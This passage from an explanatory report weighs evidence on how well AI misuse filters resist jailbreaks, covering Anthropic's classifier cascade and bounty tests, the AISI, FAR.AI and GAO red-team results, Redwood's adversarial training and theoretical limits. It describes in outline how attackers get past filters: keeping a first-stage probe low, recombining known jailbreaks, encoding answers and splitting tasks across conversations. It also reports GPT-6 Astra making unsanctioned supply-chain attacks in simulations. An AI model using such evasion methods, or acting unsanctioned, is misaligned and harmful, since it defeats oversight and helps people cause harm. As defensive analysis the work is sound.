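In this design, the first-stage classifier accounts for 77% of the compute. The production system, which Cunningham and colleagues tested on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, therefore replaces it with a probe. The team estimates that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model. Because the probe uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, the system uses an average of 0.055 × 3, or about 0.17 units. That is about an eighth of the 1.3 units used with the classifier, which matches the saving the team reports.

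The probe's score can jump at a single token for no good reason, so Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens. They also changed how much each token counts in training. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph, but one then turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe to score the shared opening at 50%, because half of the answers that begin this way are labelled harmful. The team instead weights each token in proportion to exp(z/τ), where z is the averaged score before its conversion to a probability and τ is a constant set to 1. If three positions have z values of −3, −3 and 2, the last one gets almost 99% of the weight, so training barely penalises the probe for treating the opening as harmless.

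The same weighting penalizes false alarms. If the probe gives a high score to any part of a harmless answer, that part makes up most of the error, and training lowers the score. This suits a filter that stops an answer at the first flag.

For an escalated exchange, the system combines both opinions:

z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

If the probe gives 2 and the stronger classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25. A system that blocks scores above zero (a threshold invented for this example) would let the exchange through, because the classifier's negative score outweighs the probe's positive one.

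The weak point of any such cascade is its first stage. The stronger classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe escalates, so an attack that keeps the probe's score low gets past both. The probe escalates about 110 exchanges for every one that the system refuses, which leaves a wide margin for error. Anthropic also argues that a model's internal state is much harder to manipulate than its answers. Google's experience with probes in Gemini is less reassuring.

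### Four versions against paid attackers

Cunningham and colleagues offered bounties of up to $25,000 or $35,000 for attacks on four systems: the older pair of input and output classifiers, the exchange classifier alone, the cascade that starts with a low-compute classifier, and the production system with the probe. Attackers tried to get answers to eight questions. The team counted a high-risk failure when a single attack method got the system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

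| System | High-risk failures | Red-teaming queries | Failures per million queries | 95% range per million | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (older pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 1.1 to 32 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 21 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.13 to 28 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

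The failure rate falls from each row to the next, but the counts are too small to support Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the production system is the most robust of the four. One failure in 198,000 queries is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.13 to 28 per million, and the top of that range is higher than the rate observed for the older pair.

Comparing the older pair directly with the production system gives a similar answer. They had 14 failures between them, and the production system received 22% of their combined queries. If both were equally weak, each failure would have a 22% chance of occurring in the production system, which would have at most one failure about 15% of the time. Its result is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

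The evidence for reading answers together with their requests is somewhat stronger. All three newer systems do this, and together they had 8 failures in 993,000 queries. If their true failure rate were the same as the older pair's, a result at least this good would occur between 4% and 5% of the time. However, the systems were grouped this way after the results were known, so this comparison is less reliable than one planned in advance.

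The true range is also wider than the table shows, because these calculations treat every query as an independent trial. In practice, one person may send thousands of variations on a single idea. The failure rate depends on how attackers work, too. If they start using scripts and send twice as many queries to find the same number of weaknesses, the rate per query halves even though the filter is no better.

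The test conditions also changed between versions. Before testing the cascade, the team replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their grading criteria, and moved more of the prize money to methods that worked on many questions. The team used this format again for the production system. The guarded model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5, although the team expects this to matter little because the classifiers provide most of the protection. Some of the changes probably made the later tests harder for the filter, which would mean the table understates its improvement, but the new questions could have made them easier.

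The decline is clearer for universal jailbreaks, the most serious failures, in which one method gets the model to answer all eight questions. Participants found four for the older pair, one for the exchange classifier, and none for the cascade or the production system. In an earlier abstract, Cunningham and colleagues presented the cascade as their production-grade defence and reported protection against universal jailbreaks after more than 560,000 queries. A footnote in the later version of the paper adds that expert attackers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

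That footnote also matters for the production system. The bounty that found no universal jailbreak there was of the same kind and involved about a third as many queries, so it could have missed weaknesses just as the cascade's bounty did. Participants spent about 1,736 hours in total attacking the production system. By the 3/n rule, finding no universal jailbreak in that time shows only that attackers like those in the bounty would need at least about 580 hours on average to find one.

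The times that successful attackers report can be misleading because they leave out everyone who searched and found nothing. Those who found the four universal jailbreaks for the older pair said they had needed 27 hours on average, and the one high-risk failure in the production system took 30. When all participants' time is included, the production system had one high-risk failure in about 1,736 hours. A developer estimating how long a filter will last against the public needs this larger number, though the shorter times show how quickly the right person can succeed.

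The evidence on computing and refusals is much stronger than the evidence on robustness, because the team could measure both on large amounts of traffic without waiting for rare events. The production system needs about a fortieth of the computing that the exchange classifier needed, and Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computing used for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The company also advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the older pair in the table, which the team had rebuilt and retuned, refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the production system refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. Anthropic has convincingly shown that it can run a filter at least roughly as strong as its earlier ones with very little extra computing.

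### Who gets blocked by mistake

Even if a filter refuses only 0.05% of traffic, most of those refusals will be mistakes if malicious requests are rare enough. Suppose a service handles a billion exchanges, of which 1,000 are malicious, and its filter refuses 95% of the malicious ones and 0.05% of all traffic. Of its 500,000 refusals, 950 are correct, or about one in 526. The other 499,050 affect people who did nothing wrong. For half of its refusals to be correct, the filter could wrongly refuse only about one harmless exchange in a million, roughly 500 times fewer than it does.

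This limits what a company can do in response to a flag. It can reasonably withhold one answer, but closing an account after every flag would remove more than 500 innocent customers for each malicious one. Human review is also expensive. At five minutes per flag, 500,000 flags would keep about 20 people busy for a year.

Repeated flags are better evidence than a single flag, but only if false flags fall at random. If each exchange has a 0.05% chance of a false flag, about one in 50,000 innocent users would collect three or more flags over 100 exchanges. In practice, false flags cluster around certain subjects. Sharma and colleagues found that their filter's extra refusals were more noticeable on harmless chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Suppose the overall rate is still 0.05%,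 but biology makes up 0.5% of exchanges and attracts all the false flags. One in ten biology exchanges would then be flagged, and a biologist with 100 such exchanges would collect about ten flags, far more than a careful attacker would.

Biologists encountered a much stricter filter in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic said in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, that it had set the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers all subjects and counts sessions, so it is not directly comparable with the production system's rate of 0.05% of exchanges in the 2026 paper. But if a session had 20 exchanges (an invented number) and flags fell at random, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges, five times the production system's rate. The refusal rate in that paper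 was low because of where Anthropic set the threshold, and it set a stricter one for a model it considered more dangerous.

Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Its tests had indicated that the model could give a malicious user significant uplift, and a precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. An anonymous biologist, writing in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, complained that safeguards like these keep people from asking about their own health or their undergraduate coursework. The post is an opinion piece and doesn't count such cases, but Anthropic concedes that it knowingly blocked many legitimate users.

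Anthropic limits the harm from false positives by passing blocked requests to a less capable model, currently Opus 5 for biology. A student whose question about enzymes is wrongly flagged still gets an answer, probably a good one, while an attacker loses access to the abilities that made Fable 5 dangerous. This makes a strict threshold much easier to justify than if every flagged request were refused.

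It still has drawbacks for the user. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the filter checks everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. After a switch, the rest of the conversation stays with the weaker model unless the user changes it back. Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it blocks before the answer begins, including harmless ones blocked by mistake. The charge is meant to make coordinated attacks on the filter more expensive.

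In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology requests that fell back to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic says it checked that the new filter still generally fires on harmful requests, but it gives no figure, so it is unclear how many more attacks, if any, the filter now misses. Fable 5 still passes requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic does not recommend it for professional biology research or drug development.

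In those fields, it can be hard even to tell whether a block was a mistake. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of people using Claude for potentially dangerous biological research. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, the researchers had got around the company's geographic restrictions and hidden the purpose of their work, and Anthropic shut down accounts without knowing whether anyone meant harm. One scientist had wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus. The virologist Kristian Andersen told *Science* that many of the experiments, if not all, were basic biology, according to the Greek news report *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;* from Dnews. Both sides could be right, since the same experiment can serve a vaccine or a weapon. A developer measuring false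 positives must first decide how to label such cases, and the measured rate depends on that decision.

One option is to identify the professionals and give them a looser filter. For computer security, Anthropic already offers a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the safeguards lifted. Other security professionals can apply to its Cyber Verification Program for easier access to the Opus models. For biology, its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser safeguards. The AI vendor IntuitionLabs describes this program as invitation-only, which would leave out many of the researchers whom the general filter blocks.

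The base-rate example shows why such schemes are attractive. Suppose that 400,000 of the 500,000 flags come from professionals whom the company could verify, and that none of the 1,000 malicious exchanges come from them. After the professionals move to their own service, the general filter raises 100,000 flags, of which 950 are still correct. That is about one in 105, up from one in 526, and the filter is just as strict for everyone else.

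The calculation depends on the assumption that no malicious user passes verification. Malicious users have a reason to steal or rent verified accounts, which have looser filters, and a trained scientist with bad intentions needs less help from the model than a novice. Checking someone's employer and qualifications reveals little about what they plan to do. Some of the requests in Anthropic's September cases came through a platform that serves virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions, and many of those virologists could presumably have proved they were professional biologists.

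## What have independent testers found across different products?

A developer that tests its own filter chooses the attackers, the questions and the definition of success, and it usually compares the result with its own previous model. Outside testers can make different choices and test several companies' products. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the nonprofit FAR.AI and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, have all done this. All three got harmful help from leading AI models, but it took anywhere from minutes to many hours, and FAR.AI's method failed against two of the four models it was used on.

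### Ten minutes for one system, seven hours for another

AISI is a government body that often works with the companies whose models it tests. Its testers pose as attackers and search for universal jailbreaks. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, they found one in every system whose safeguards they tested. The answers they got were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This suggests skilled attackers can avoid most of the accuracy loss that Anthropic saw in attacks on its older filters.

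Testers now need more effort to get past safeguards, at least in the best-defended subject. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests for help with biological misuse. For the earlier system, an expert took 10 minutes to find and exploit a weakness that was already public. For the later one, AISI had to invent a new universal jailbreak, which took more than seven hours of expert work. AISI describes this as a roughly 40-fold increase and expects a novice would need far longer.

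Each figure comes from one successful search, so luck could account for part of the difference. If both systems were equally hard to break and every hour of work had the same chance of producing a break, the chance that the later search would take at least 42 times as long as the earlier one (seven hours against ten minutes) would be 1/(1 + 42), or about 2.3%. The later system was therefore probably harder to break, but two searches are too few to tell by how much. Still assuming a constant hourly chance for each system, the 95% range for the true ratio runs from just over 1 to about 1,600. AISI also picked this pair as an example of progress, which makes a lucky contrast more likely than the 2.3% suggests.

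The two times also measure different kinds of work, since the seven hours went into inventing an attack and ten minutes is roughly enough to look one up. The ten-minute result mostly shows that the developer had not fixed a weakness that was already public.

AISI credits the progress to additional layers of safeguards, including better refusal training, real-time monitoring, and more effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly. Not all companies have made this effort. In AISI's most recent tests, basic jailbreaks that anyone can find worked on some systems, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak.

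Protection can vary just as much within a single product. AISI found it much easier to jailbreak a model for other kinds of harm than for biological misuse. One reason is that a company may train a monitoring model on only one kind of danger, which leaves other subjects less protected. Another is that subjects with few harmless uses are easier to block without annoying customers. Even within one subject, some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. Developers also sell some customers more permissive access, such as an interface for training the model further or one without some of the filters, which AISI warns can add weaknesses. The time it takes to break a product's safeguards therefore means little unless the tester also states the subject and the kind of access.

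AISI found little sign that more intelligent models are harder to fool. It compared how often attacks from a public competition on AI agent security worked on each model with the model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. In a linear fit, GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). A more capable model may be easier to attack if its monitor is less capable, because the attacker and the model can communicate in a language the monitor can't interpret. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into defences. The competition covered many kinds of harmful request, so the figure may not apply to the narrow filters for biology.

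In February 2026 AISI reported an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such attacks mean that hours of human testing can overstate how secure a filter is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people working by hand need 1,000 hours on average to break a filter, while a program takes an expert one hour to set up and then runs unattended. A developer who pays for 500 hours of human testing has a 61% chance of seeing no break, although an attacker with the program could break the filter with only one hour of labour. The main limits on that attacker are the price of computing and the risk that the company notices the traffic and closes the accounts. If human testers found no break before such a program existed, their result also becomes weaker evidence afterwards, because they no longer resemble the most dangerous attackers.

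### What it costs to break a model

FAR.AI measures how much money it takes to jailbreak a model, rather than how much time. For its AI Security Leaderboard, launched on 29 July 2026, it broke known jailbreaks into building blocks and wrote a toolkit that automatically recombines them into a vast range of attacks. It then tested four leading models under identical conditions with several hundred thousand prompts. The harmful requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* defines a model's price as the estimated cost, for someone who has the toolkit, of finding a jailbreak that counts as universal under FAR.AI's three-quarters cut-off.

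FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok was the cheapest to break. An attacker would need $58 to develop an attack that worked in every domain tested, or $24 for one that worked only in the cyber domain. Breaking Gemini cost less than $300. If a universal jailbreak exists for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI estimates that finding it with the same method would probably cost more than $14,000.

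A simplified example shows how a price like this can arise and how uncertain it is when no attack succeeds. Suppose it costs $10 to try one attack on a full set of harmful requests. If one attack in six works on a model, someone who tries them at random will spend about $60 on average before one succeeds. If 1,400 attacks in a row fail on another model, the attacker has spent $14,000 without success. By the 3/n rule, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,400, and at that rate a jailbreak would cost about $4,700 on average.

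The attacks also share building blocks, so the 1,400 failures may amount to far fewer independent trials. They provide almost no evidence about attacks that use a new block.

FAR.AI calls its own figures optimistic because they assume a low-effort attacker, whereas an expert can learn from what works and improve on it. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also held some attacks back. But the prices are too low in one respect, because a real attacker would first have to build something similar to FAR.AI's toolkit. This is less of an obstacle for the weaker models, since some of the successful jailbreaks used parts that anyone can find on public forums and code repositories in about 15 minutes.

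The ranking is more trustworthy than the prices because all four models faced the same attacks. It is also consistent with AISI's record of getting through every system it tested, because AISI's experts can invent new methods when the known ones fail, while FAR.AI's toolkit only recombines existing methods. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the toolkit, but that is weak evidence that they would withstand a week of testing by AISI. Publishing the ranking may also make it a worse measure, because developers now have a reason to block the attacks FAR.AI uses. Doing so would raise their models' prices in the tests without necessarily making the models safer against new attacks. FAR.AI plans to keep updating the tests as attacks and defences change.

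FAR.AI goes further and concludes from the gap that weak security "is a choice, not a limit of technology". Every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and other companies already run defences against each class. This is a good argument that Grok and Gemini could be much harder to break than they were. But the prices don't measure how many harmless requests each model blocks. Fable 5 still had its strict launch filter for biology when FAR.AI published its results. Anthropic loosened that filter in August, so some of Fable 5's advantage in biology may have been temporary. A fair comparison would give each model's price together with its refusal rate on ordinary questions in the same subject.

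The gap also matters to the companies with strong filters. FAR.AI argues that the security of all these products together depends greatly on the weakest ones, because someone whom Claude refuses can try Grok. How far this is true depends on what the weaker model can do. Switching products gains an attacker nothing if only the best-defended model can help with a difficult step. But if every leading model has the information, an attacker only needs to get past the weakest filter.

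### A covert test by government auditors

GAO's investigators behaved more like ordinary users. In spring 2026, without the companies' knowledge, they used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to plan simulated attacks, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO chose the four most used platforms and randomly assigned two to a scenario intended to cause mass casualties and two to one intended to cause economic damage. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

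GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, published on 18 November 2026, describes tests of four platforms. Each platform denied requests, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques, and within 12 hours every platform had given them information that someone could use to plan an attack. GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. It withholds the prompts and does not reveal which platform produced which result.

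The companies reacted too late to prevent any of this. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Half a day was too short for account review to help in these tests. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not determine whether these were safety measures or errors.

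Anthropic objected that the tests captured a single point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and could not support comparisons among platforms. GAO agreed on all three points, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Even if the attempts were a random sample, four successes in four attempts would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 47%, since 0.47^4 is about 5%. The small sample matters less for GAO's main finding, because one success is enough to show that a determined user could get past a product's safeguards, and GAO had one for each of the four products.

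OpenAI complained that GAO did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution to the plans from what the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis had supplied. MeriTalk reports that the investigators drew on outside sources and their own experience when they assembled the plans. GAO answered that ChatGPT had provided information that could be used in an attack. The safeguards failed if ChatGPT gave any harmful help, but a person without the investigators' experience might not have been able to turn the same answers into a plan. Some answers also contained errors. IBTimes UK mentions inaccurate maps and overlooked obstacles, which an experienced planner might be more likely to notice than a novice.

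Anthropic also questioned whether the chatbots offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search. This is the most serious gap in the study, because without that comparison nobody can tell how much the chatbots helped. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. Yet in its public summary, GAO concedes that the information was not new but says that the platforms turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". That contrast is a judgement, because the study had no second group of investigators who used only a search engine.

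AISI ran a comparison of this kind in biology, asking non-experts to write laboratory protocols with either leading AI models or the internet alone. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the AI group (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), about 34% of the AI group would have. The result makes it plausible that chatbots help with planning in other fields, but the effect could be much larger or smaller for the tasks GAO chose, where much of the work is gathering public facts.

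GAO's scenarios involved conventional attacks, which fall outside the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects for which Anthropic built its strictest filters. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well those filters work. They are consistent with AISI's finding that companies guard against misuse better in biology than in most other subjects.

The Center for Internet Security's *An Examination of Generative AI and Physical Threat Planning* (2026) describes a test of one jailbreak strategy on three popular platforms between August and December 2025. Its analysts judged, with moderate confidence, that such models are unlikely to improve their safety measures significantly while remaining fully useful for legitimate purposes. Anthropic's low refusal rates show that this judgment is too pessimistic for narrow technical subjects. It is more convincing for conventional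 physical attacks, because ordinary people ask many of the same questions about buildings, travel or public events every day.

GAO's secrecy about its methods keeps others from copying them, but it also makes the failures harder to fix. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says Anthropic asked for more details so it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, replied that it had improved every layer of its technology since the tests. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models.

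### Why minutes, dollars and success rates do not convert

The three testers differed in almost everything that affects the result:

| Tester | Attackers | Access | Subject | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (break times) | Expert red-teamers | Often in partnership with the developer | Biological misuse | One method that gets a high rate of compliance with harmful requests | 10 minutes; more than 7 hours |
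| FAR.AI | A toolkit that recombines known attacks | Identical conditions for four models | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats | One method that works on more than three quarters of the requests in a domain | $58 to more than $14,000 |
| GAO | Auditors who used common techniques | Consumer products, without the companies' knowledge | Two conventional attack scenarios | Enough usable information to plan an attack | Under 12 hours each |

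Multiplying hours by a wage doesn't make GAO's result comparable with FAR.AI's, because the two figures measure different things. GAO's 12 hours are an upper limit on the time it took to get a whole plan. FAR.AI's $300 is what it costs someone who already has a system for finding jailbreak methods to find one. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, AISI's seven-hour jailbreak would cost $700 and GAO's 12 hours would cost $1,200. The chatbots in GAO's test would then seem about four times as hard to break as Gemini 3.1 Pro was in FAR.AI's, although one of them was also a Gemini model.

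Using a different wage would not solve the problem, because two filters can rank differently depending on who attacks them. One filter might stop every known jailbreak but have an unusual flaw that an expert would notice in five hours. Running FAR.AI's toolkit against it might cost $20,000 and find nothing. A second filter might miss one obscure combination of known tricks. The toolkit would find it for $2,000 because it tries every combination, while an expert working by hand would need 50 hours. The first filter is ten times as strong as the second when measured in dollars, but a tenth as strong when measured in hours. Which is safer depends on whether the developer is more worried about experts or about people who run other people's tools.

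How testers define success can change a result just as much. Suppose a jailbreak has an independent 70% chance of working on each of ten test questions. It then has an 85% chance of working on more than half of them, a 38% chance of working on more than three quarters and a 3% chance of working on all ten. One study could count this method as universal while another counts it as a failure. Testers also judge the answers differently. AISI's comparison of break times recorded whether the model complied, not whether the information was accurate or a novice could use it. GAO checked whether the information was viable, but it wanted only one plan from each platform, not a method that would work on other requests.

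Another weakness of success rates is that they depend on the attacks in the sample. In AISI's comparison of capability and robustness, the rates came from attacks selected from competition submissions. Selected attacks usually succeed more often than unselected ones, and using them may be unfair to the models on which people developed them. These rates can help to rank models that faced the same attacks, but they do not measure the chance that the next attacker will succeed.

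### The newest models

All three tests took place before the release of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, so they don't show how well those models resist misuse. In September 2026 AISI published an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, which found that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. That evaluation measured what the model does when nobody has asked for an attack, so it doesn't show how well its filters stop malicious users.

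An OpenAI spokesperson said that GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since made considerable safety improvements, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI also sent Astra the requests behind 325 of the responses in GAO's test, and that Astra generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. GAO's report does not independently verify this result.

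Even if the result is accurate, the replay was a much easier test than the original. GAO's investigators had written those requests for an older model. When that model refused requests in spring 2026, they adjusted their approach and kept going until they got what they wanted. In the replay, Astra received a fixed list of requests, and nobody changed the next one after a refusal.

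## Can training or theory close every gap?

In adversarial training, developers add each jailbreak they find to the filter's training data, retrain the filter and have testers look for another. If the failures eventually ran out, enough rounds would produce a filter that never fails. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tested this idea directly in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), though with models that were small even for that year.

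### Redwood's injury filter

The team worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and chose a task in which anyone could recognise a failure. A language model trained on fan fiction received three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. A classifier had to block any proposed sentence in which a character suffered an injury at least as bad as a cut or a bruise. If the classifier blocked a sentence, the model proposed another. The team wanted a system that never let an injury through, as practice for settings where a single failure could be catastrophic.

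They first trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, each consisting of an opening and its continuation. Three rounds of attack followed:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 snippets by hand that they considered injurious but that the classifier scored as safe.
- GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten attacks, which produced 12,514 more examples that got past the classifier.
- Contractors produced 4,904 rewrites with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score.

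After each round, the team trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. Labellers judged 46% of the handwritten snippets, 21% of the paraphrases and 62% of the rewrites to be injurious, a total of about 6,400 real failures.

The team then timed contractors as they searched for new failures (95% intervals in brackets):

| | Baseline classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
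| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

Training roughly doubled the time it took to find a failure, but the tool offset most of that gain. A contractor using the tool needed 26 minutes to find a failure in the trained classifier, only slightly longer than a contractor without the tool had needed for the untrained one.

Training made no visible difference on ordinary snippets that nobody had written as attacks. The team collected 100,033 of these, of which 2,447 were injurious. The baseline and the final classifier each missed two of the injurious snippets and blocked about a quarter of the harmless ones. Since the baseline did equally well, the low miss rate came from the strict threshold, which blocked anything scoring above about 0.2%. The test also could not have detected even a halving of the miss rate, because two misses are compatible with a true rate anywhere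 from 0.01% to 0.3%.

Such a strict threshold is workable for a story generator because it can always produce another sentence. Human raters liked the filtered continuations about as much as the unfiltered ones. But when a filter blocks a chatbot's answer to a specific question, the user has no such substitute.

Redwood's first announcement of its injury classifier project was optimistic. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (September 2022), Daniel Ziegler withdrew much of that optimism and wrote that the project "fell well short" of its target. After the paper came out, a colleague had used the tool for about 40 minutes to come up with a continuation in which a man dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious.

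The contractors had mostly found borderline cases, such as a hint that someone had died earlier. Redwood had asked them to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they had no reason to look for blatant failures. As a result, the classifier never trained on any. Many contractors also reused a few simple tactics. dmz suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of these attacks, without getting better at recognising injuries.

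The classifier was also too small to learn much from the attacks. At a cut-off of 50%, it labelled as harmless more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites it had not been trained on, although most of them were injurious. A larger model, more frequent retraining and a search for the worst failures might have done much better, and the reassessment does not claim to show that adversarial training fails.

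### Why the doubling cannot be extrapolated

The search time doubled once over the three rounds combined. Filters that would perform very differently in later rounds can all show that same doubling, so it doesn't establish that the trend will continue. If it did continue, ten more doublings would turn 26 minutes into 444 hours, and the filter would be very good.

Suppose a filter has ten weaknesses, each of which takes 200 minutes to find on average. An attacker who needs only one will find it in 20 minutes on average. Repairing five weaknesses raises this to 40 minutes, and repairing the other five leaves nothing to find. Suppose a second filter has one obvious weakness, which takes 40 minutes to find on average, and many thousands of obscure ones, the first of which also takes 40 minutes to find on average. The attacker again needs 20 minutes, and repairing the obvious weakness raises this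 to 40. After that, each repair removes one weakness among thousands, so the time hardly changes.

Redwood's results do not distinguish between these two. But examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so training had not created many new weaknesses. Contractors were mostly finding old ones they had missed, and nobody knows how many more there were.

The times also apply only to people who attack the way these contractors did. A new tool can suddenly cut the search time, as Redwood's own tool did. Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers on far more varied attacks, and breaking them takes hours or days instead of minutes. But experts have found universal jailbreaks for several versions, so the more recent results don't show that training eventually removes every failure either.

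### Behaviour that training makes rare

Mathematics might settle what testing cannot. Several papers prove that some failures must remain, each under its own conditions.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, study refusal training and similar methods. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, a well-behaved one and a badly behaved one that contributes a small share, α. If the bad source is much more likely than the good one to produce text like the prompt, its share rises in the model's continuation.

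In a simplified version, each sentence of a suitable prompt multiplies the odds of the bad source by e^β, where β measures how different the two sources are. If the bad source starts with a share of α, it becomes the more likely one after about ln(1/α)/β sentences. With an invented β of 2 and an α of one in a million, this takes about seven sentences. If further training makes the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer, it takes just over ten. The required prompt therefore grows only slowly as the behaviour becomes rarer, and a long enough prompt can still produce the behaviour unless training removes it completely.

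The proof assumes that the model behaves like such a mixture, that the two sources remain distinguishable however long the text becomes, and that the bad source stays bad after any prompt. It also assumes that the user can write a long enough prompt. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could help in theory, but a limit of a few sentences would make a product unusable for people who paste in whole documents.

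Their experiments give the theory some support. For Llama 2 13B, an open chat model from Meta, they estimated that about three sentences should be enough to bring out an undesired behaviour, and the model's behaviour did change at about that length. However, the behaviours they tested were traits such as agreeableness, not help with weapons. Nobody can extract the "bad source" from a real model, so the team used a second model, trained to behave badly, as a stand-in.

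The theorem also doesn't cover separate classifiers. A classifier may easily recognise the prompt that makes a model misbehave, and may recognise the model's answer even more easily. The theorem is a good reason not to rely on refusal training alone, but no major developer relies on it alone for the most dangerous subjects.

### Filters that judge meaning

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider the filters themselves, starting from Rice's theorem in computer science. Under this theorem, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. No filter can therefore pass all harmless code and block all malicious code.

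The team concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. The theorem also rules out only filters that are always right. A filter that blocked every program it could not confirm to be safe would make only false-positive errors, but in practice it would block a great deal of ordinary code.

Their next argument also works for texts of limited length. Suppose a model will write its answer in any code the user asks for, and the filter sees only the encoded answer and doesn't know the code. Any harmless-looking text could then encode a forbidden one, so a filter that had to block every text with a forbidden meaning would have to block everything.

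This argument is much weaker against a filter that also checks the request, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, because the user has to tell the model which code to use. Glukhov and colleagues reply that working out what an instruction does may require running it. But a filter can treat a request for an answer in an unfamiliar code as suspicious without working out what the instruction does, though it would then also block some harmless requests, such as puzzles.

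Their most far-reaching argument is that a user can split a harmful goal into harmless parts. Someone who wants a malicious program can ask for components that each have ordinary uses, in separate conversations, and then put them together. Even a filter that classified every conversation correctly would allow all of them, because none of the answers is harmful by itself.

Splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking requests works only if the task can be divided and the user knows how the parts fit together or can get the model to explain it. Experts are more likely than novices to know this, so the tactic matters less when the concern is models helping novices. When a user splits a task across conversations, a better classifier for single conversations doesn't help, and the developer has to look for patterns across the account's conversations. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend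 treating misuse as a security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users. The only nearly complete filter they describe restricts the model to a list of approved inputs or outputs, which would make it far less useful.

### Filters weaker than the model

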